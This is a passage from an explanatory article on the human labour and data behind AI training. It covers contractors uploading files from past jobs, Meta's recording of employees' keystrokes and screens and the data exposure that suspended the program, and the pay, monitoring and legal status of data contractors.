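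Kandpal and Raffel discuss two objections to paying people for the training data they write. The first is that a software engineer who learns from a free blog post and then gets a raise doesn't owe its author a share, and a model may likewise turn what it learns into something new. Courts have not settled whether US copyright law treats training this way. The second is that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models. Kandpal and Raffel suggest that royalties could spread the cost over time, but developers would first need a reliable way to identify authors and measure what each contributed.

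Developers use trillions of words partly because the words are free. If they had to pay, they would probably also buy less text and choose it more carefully. The estimate therefore measures the unpaid work that went into existing models, but not what developers would spend if text had a price.

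## Confidentiality, consent and working conditions

An accountant who is paid for an old reconciliation may not have had the right to sell it. Preference labels seldom raise this problem, because the rater only chooses between two answers that a model wrote. A record of real work can contain an employer's secrets and other people's personal details, as well as the skill the worker earns a living from.

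The law firm in the accounting task is fictional, but a real firm could not easily share 90 files like these. The bank statements would show who pays the firm, and the ledger would show which clients are in lawsuits and how much they spend on them. The contract attorneys' invoices might include home addresses and bank details. The addendum would reveal terms the firm had negotiated privately.

In the United States, workers can generally take the skills they gain in one job to the next, but not trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it and that the owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. The employer also usually owns the copyright in documents that employees write for work. An accountant can therefore teach a model how to reconcile a ledger but can't hand over an addendum written for an employer. Deleting clients' names from an employer's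 spreadsheet doesn't give the accountant rights to the rest of it.

### Files from past jobs

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, the training-data business of the job platform Handshake, were asking contractors to upload work from their past and current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* summarizes the report. The companies wanted the files themselves, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code, and preferred complex work that had taken hours or days. Contractors had to pair each file with the original request, for example a manager's instructions. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, they could also invent examples if these realistically reflected how someone would respond at work.

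The internal document that WIRED saw gives the purpose as evaluation, "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks". OpenAI had built GDPval from professionals' real work in a similar way. The file leaves the former employer's control whether it is used for evaluation or training, but training could spread a secret further because the model might later reproduce parts of the file for other users.

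OpenAI made the contractors responsible for removing personal information, confidential data and unpublished business information, such as details of unreleased products. It directed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for help. A contractor who pasted the original file into that tool could breach confidentiality before uploading anything to Handshake.

Lawyers warned that this arrangement relies heavily on each contractor to judge what is confidential. They also said that cleaning a file can miss information embedded in code or structured data, or clues in the context. Contractors could face disputes with former employers, and OpenAI could face legal claims. Under US law, a company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it knows, or has reason to know, that the supplier broke a duty of secrecy. OpenAI's written instructions might help its defence, but they show that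 it expected contractors to have confidential material. WIRED could not establish what warranties or audits the two companies used to limit the risk.

Thorough cleaning can also ruin the task. If the accountant changes the $23,500 in the ledger but forgets one invoice, the files contradict each other. If the accountant removes the addendum, nobody can tell that the fees are in the wrong account. Removing only the names may not be enough either, since someone who worked on the lawsuit could recognize the amounts and dates.

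Inventing the files avoids much of this difficulty. 凤凰网's feature on people who train AI describes projects that Mercor calls "world-building". Contractors from one profession act as a team, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat program. They produce a hundred or more files about a made-up situation, such as a mining company deciding whether to go into data centers. Another team then uses the files to find requests that a model can't handle, and writes answers and rubrics for them. This takes a lot of labour, and one worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on the files for several days in a row.

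| Source of the data | Who agrees to share it | Who may have no say |
|---|---|---|
| Files from a past job | The contractor | The former employer, its clients and colleagues who worked on the files |
| Recordings of employees | The employer | Employees who can't opt out, and people whose messages appear on their screens |
| An invented company | The contractors who create it | Usually nobody, unless contractors copy documents they remember from a real employer |

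### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to collect training data. The program, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites, and took occasional screenshots (heise online, *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*). OpenCUA turned similar recordings into training data. Meta said its models still had trouble with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that the company was working towards a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them.

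Employees asked how Meta would protect their health and financial information, since the software could record them while they used Gmail. Bosworth replied that they might do best not to check personal email on a work computer, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He also told them they could not opt out on a company laptop. That same week, Meta confirmed plans to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, which made it harder to see the recordings as harmless help for a colleague's research.

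Bosworth said the project had completed a privacy review. According to a copy of the employees' petition that reasonableklout posted as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, people who asked what reviews Meta had done did not receive a completed one. Both statements could be true if Meta did a review but didn't show it to staff.

The protest became public in May. To Vima reports that employees put up flyers on vending machines and in bathrooms and meeting rooms with the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" Reuters reported that MCI was collecting more than Meta had first disclosed and storing it without encryption. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, assured staff that nobody was watching what they did. In remarks that Common Dreams quotes, he said that models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that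 Meta was feeding the recordings into its AI model.

In June, after more than 1,500 people signed the petition, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a full exemption, but the memo did not explain who would qualify, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. An employee can pause the recording before opening an immigration form, but can't anticipate a colleague's message about an illness. The organizers continued to demand that Meta scrap the program, and the petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

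A security failure stopped the program soon afterwards. On 18 June, Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the databases of recorded information. Engineers installed a fix within four hours, but it didn't work, and on 22 June another engineer warned that the data was still exposed, according to Outlook Business. Meta suspended MCI that day. The exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but for at least four days its access controls could not guarantee Zuckerberg's promise that nobody was looking at the recordings.

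MCI was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta has not publicly confirmed since then whether it has restarted the program or permanently cancelled it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the company indicated participation would be optional if it brought the program back. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who announced the June changes, said Meta had gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value.

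Meta has not disclosed whether it trained a model on the recordings. Zuckerberg's remarks in May suggest it had at least started to, but he didn't identify a model or a result. This matters to the people recorded because deleting the files would not remove what a model had already learned from them.

Besides recording staff, Meta moved about 6,500 engineers into AI training roles in May, a reassignment that employees called "the draft". Six weeks later, it told them they could each choose whether to help, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

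### Why Meta left out its European staff

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect only what they need for a stated purpose. Employees' consent is a weak basis because European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse a request from their employer. According to heise online, Italian law also explicitly forbids logging what employees do, and German law allows employers to record keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a serious crime.

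Platformer concludes that Meta can't run MCI in Europe, while Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, says only that such surveillance may be illegal there. Excluding European computers would not necessarily exclude European employees' data, because a screenshot taken in California of a chat with a colleague in Dublin would show both people's messages.

US federal law does not limit the surveillance of workers, according to Ifeoma Ajunwa, another law professor quoted by heise online. Some states require employers to tell employees about it, but such a notice gives employees no right to refuse, so Meta could start recording its US staff without their consent.

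Companies that sell expert data are at risk of security breaches, and Mercor had one in March 2026. Besides contractors' personal information, a data company may hold tasks and rubrics for several competing developers, and these could show a rival what each developer is trying to teach its models.

### Monitoring and secrecy in contract work

Much of what is publicly known about contractors' conditions comes from Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. beSpacific carries extracts, and 凤凰网 has a Chinese translation. Most of the workers Dzieza interviewed used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

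Meta said it would not use MCI's recordings in performance reviews, but for many contractors, monitoring directly affects pay. Chris, the television writer who worked unpaid hours to appear faster, used a program called Insightful that timed his work to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. The company could deduct time the program classed as unproductive. If he went several minutes without typing, he received a message asking whether he had been working. Experts may need that long to read a contract or think through a difficult case.

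Data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to catch contractors who use AI. But the retail specialist who used chatbots turned the software off first, so it didn't stop her, and it still burdened honest contractors.

Contractors know much less about their clients than the companies know about them. Managers refer only to "the client" and give projects code names. Contractors who work out who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, even people on the same project. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some contractors worry so much about breaking these rules that they invent a second code name for online discussions, such as "Poe" for a project called "Raven".

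This secrecy protects the developers' plans, but it also limits what contractors can consent to. Ernest, a former online tutor, marked to the millisecond when people in short recordings started and stopped speaking. He guessed that he was helping AI hold more natural conversations, but nobody had told him. A contractor in his position can agree to the task and the pay but can't decide whether to support a particular product. The confidentiality rules also make it harder for contractors to show a future employer what the work involved.

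Data companies, by contrast, advertise the same people's backgrounds. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph ...", and Surge AI promotes its Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. The companies define expertise broadly when they recruit. One advertisement sought specialists in North American teenage humour who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. Contractors' credentials help to sell the data, but don't give contractors any control over how a developer uses it.

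### Good pay and sudden cancellations

Many contractors like parts of the work. Katya, the former content marketer, found her first Mercor project interesting and well paid, and said it felt like having a real job. Chris knows award-winning producers and directors who support their families this way. The advertised rates are high for work that people can do at home, and contractors can "make decent money" if they are fast and lucky and have the right expertise, according to an account excerpted in Longreads.

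However, the income is unreliable. For five weeks, managers told Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, that her project was about to resume. Another screenwriter, Ruth Fowler, writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026) that four companies hired and then dropped her on seven projects between February and April 2026. She could not avoid the problem by switching companies. Mercor said it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

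Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said conditions got worse as projects went on, with more requirements, less time and lower pay. Katya's third project resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less. She also had to write requests that a model couldn't handle, and got no extra time to do it. The companies removed people who couldn't keep up and recruited replacements.

Flexible hours help contractors less when there isn't enough work. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and contractors dropped what they were doing to claim tasks before they ran out. One job offer came with an introductory call at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. She could have declined, but she had just lost her previous project, so she joined and worked until she had to sleep.

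These interviews can't show how common such treatment is. People with bad experiences may be more willing to speak to a reporter, though fear of losing work may keep others quiet. The job market also affects how much choice people have. In August 2025, Handshake reported that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Handshake also profits from connecting jobseekers with AI training work.

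### Contractor or employee

Whether the law treats these workers as employees affects what the companies owe them. The main US wage law, the Fair Labor Standards Act, requires employers to pay employees at least the minimum wage, and most employees extra for overtime. It doesn't cover independent contractors. Courts decide whether someone is an employee by looking at the actual working relationship, including how much control the company has and how much the worker depends on the company, even if the contract calls the worker a contractor.

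Some of the conditions described in Dzieza's interviews resemble employment, including close monitoring, fixed time limits and the threat of removal for working too slowly. But people can also turn down tasks and work for several platforms, and projects may last only days, which fits contract work better. Whether workers count as employees could therefore differ between projects at the same company.

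Chris's right to pay for his unpaid hours would depend on whether he was an employee or an independent contractor. An employer generally has to pay an employee for extra work it knows or should know about, even if it never asked for it. An independent contractor has no such right under the wage law and would have to rely on the contract. In either case, Chris would have trouble proving his hours because he had switched off the program that recorded them.

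### Training a replacement

Some contractors' own jobs were already being automated. Ernest's tutoring company replaced him with a chatbot. Chris lost regular work on a television series and later learned that the production company was using ChatGPT to draft new episodes. He then accepted a job writing an entire science-fiction screenplay for a large AI company. An Emmy-winning documentary director told Mimi that the work felt like digging one's own grave.

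Newspapers and AI companies can both value the same skills for a while. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* notes that AI companies look for people who can judge whether text is clear and accurate, which is a large part of an editor's job. But a newspaper pays for that judgment with each new article, while a developer can pay for it once and use the resulting model many times. If the model works well enough to replace editors, a contractor's fee would have to make up for years of lost income, and no hourly rate in this market is set on that basis.

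A contractor who refused the work would not protect their profession, because the company can hire someone else with similar training. Contractors would have more influence if they acted together, as Meta's employees did when they won the option to pause recording. But Meta's staff had a common employer and knew who was collecting the data, while many contractors don't know which developer they are working for, and those who find out are not allowed to tell the others.
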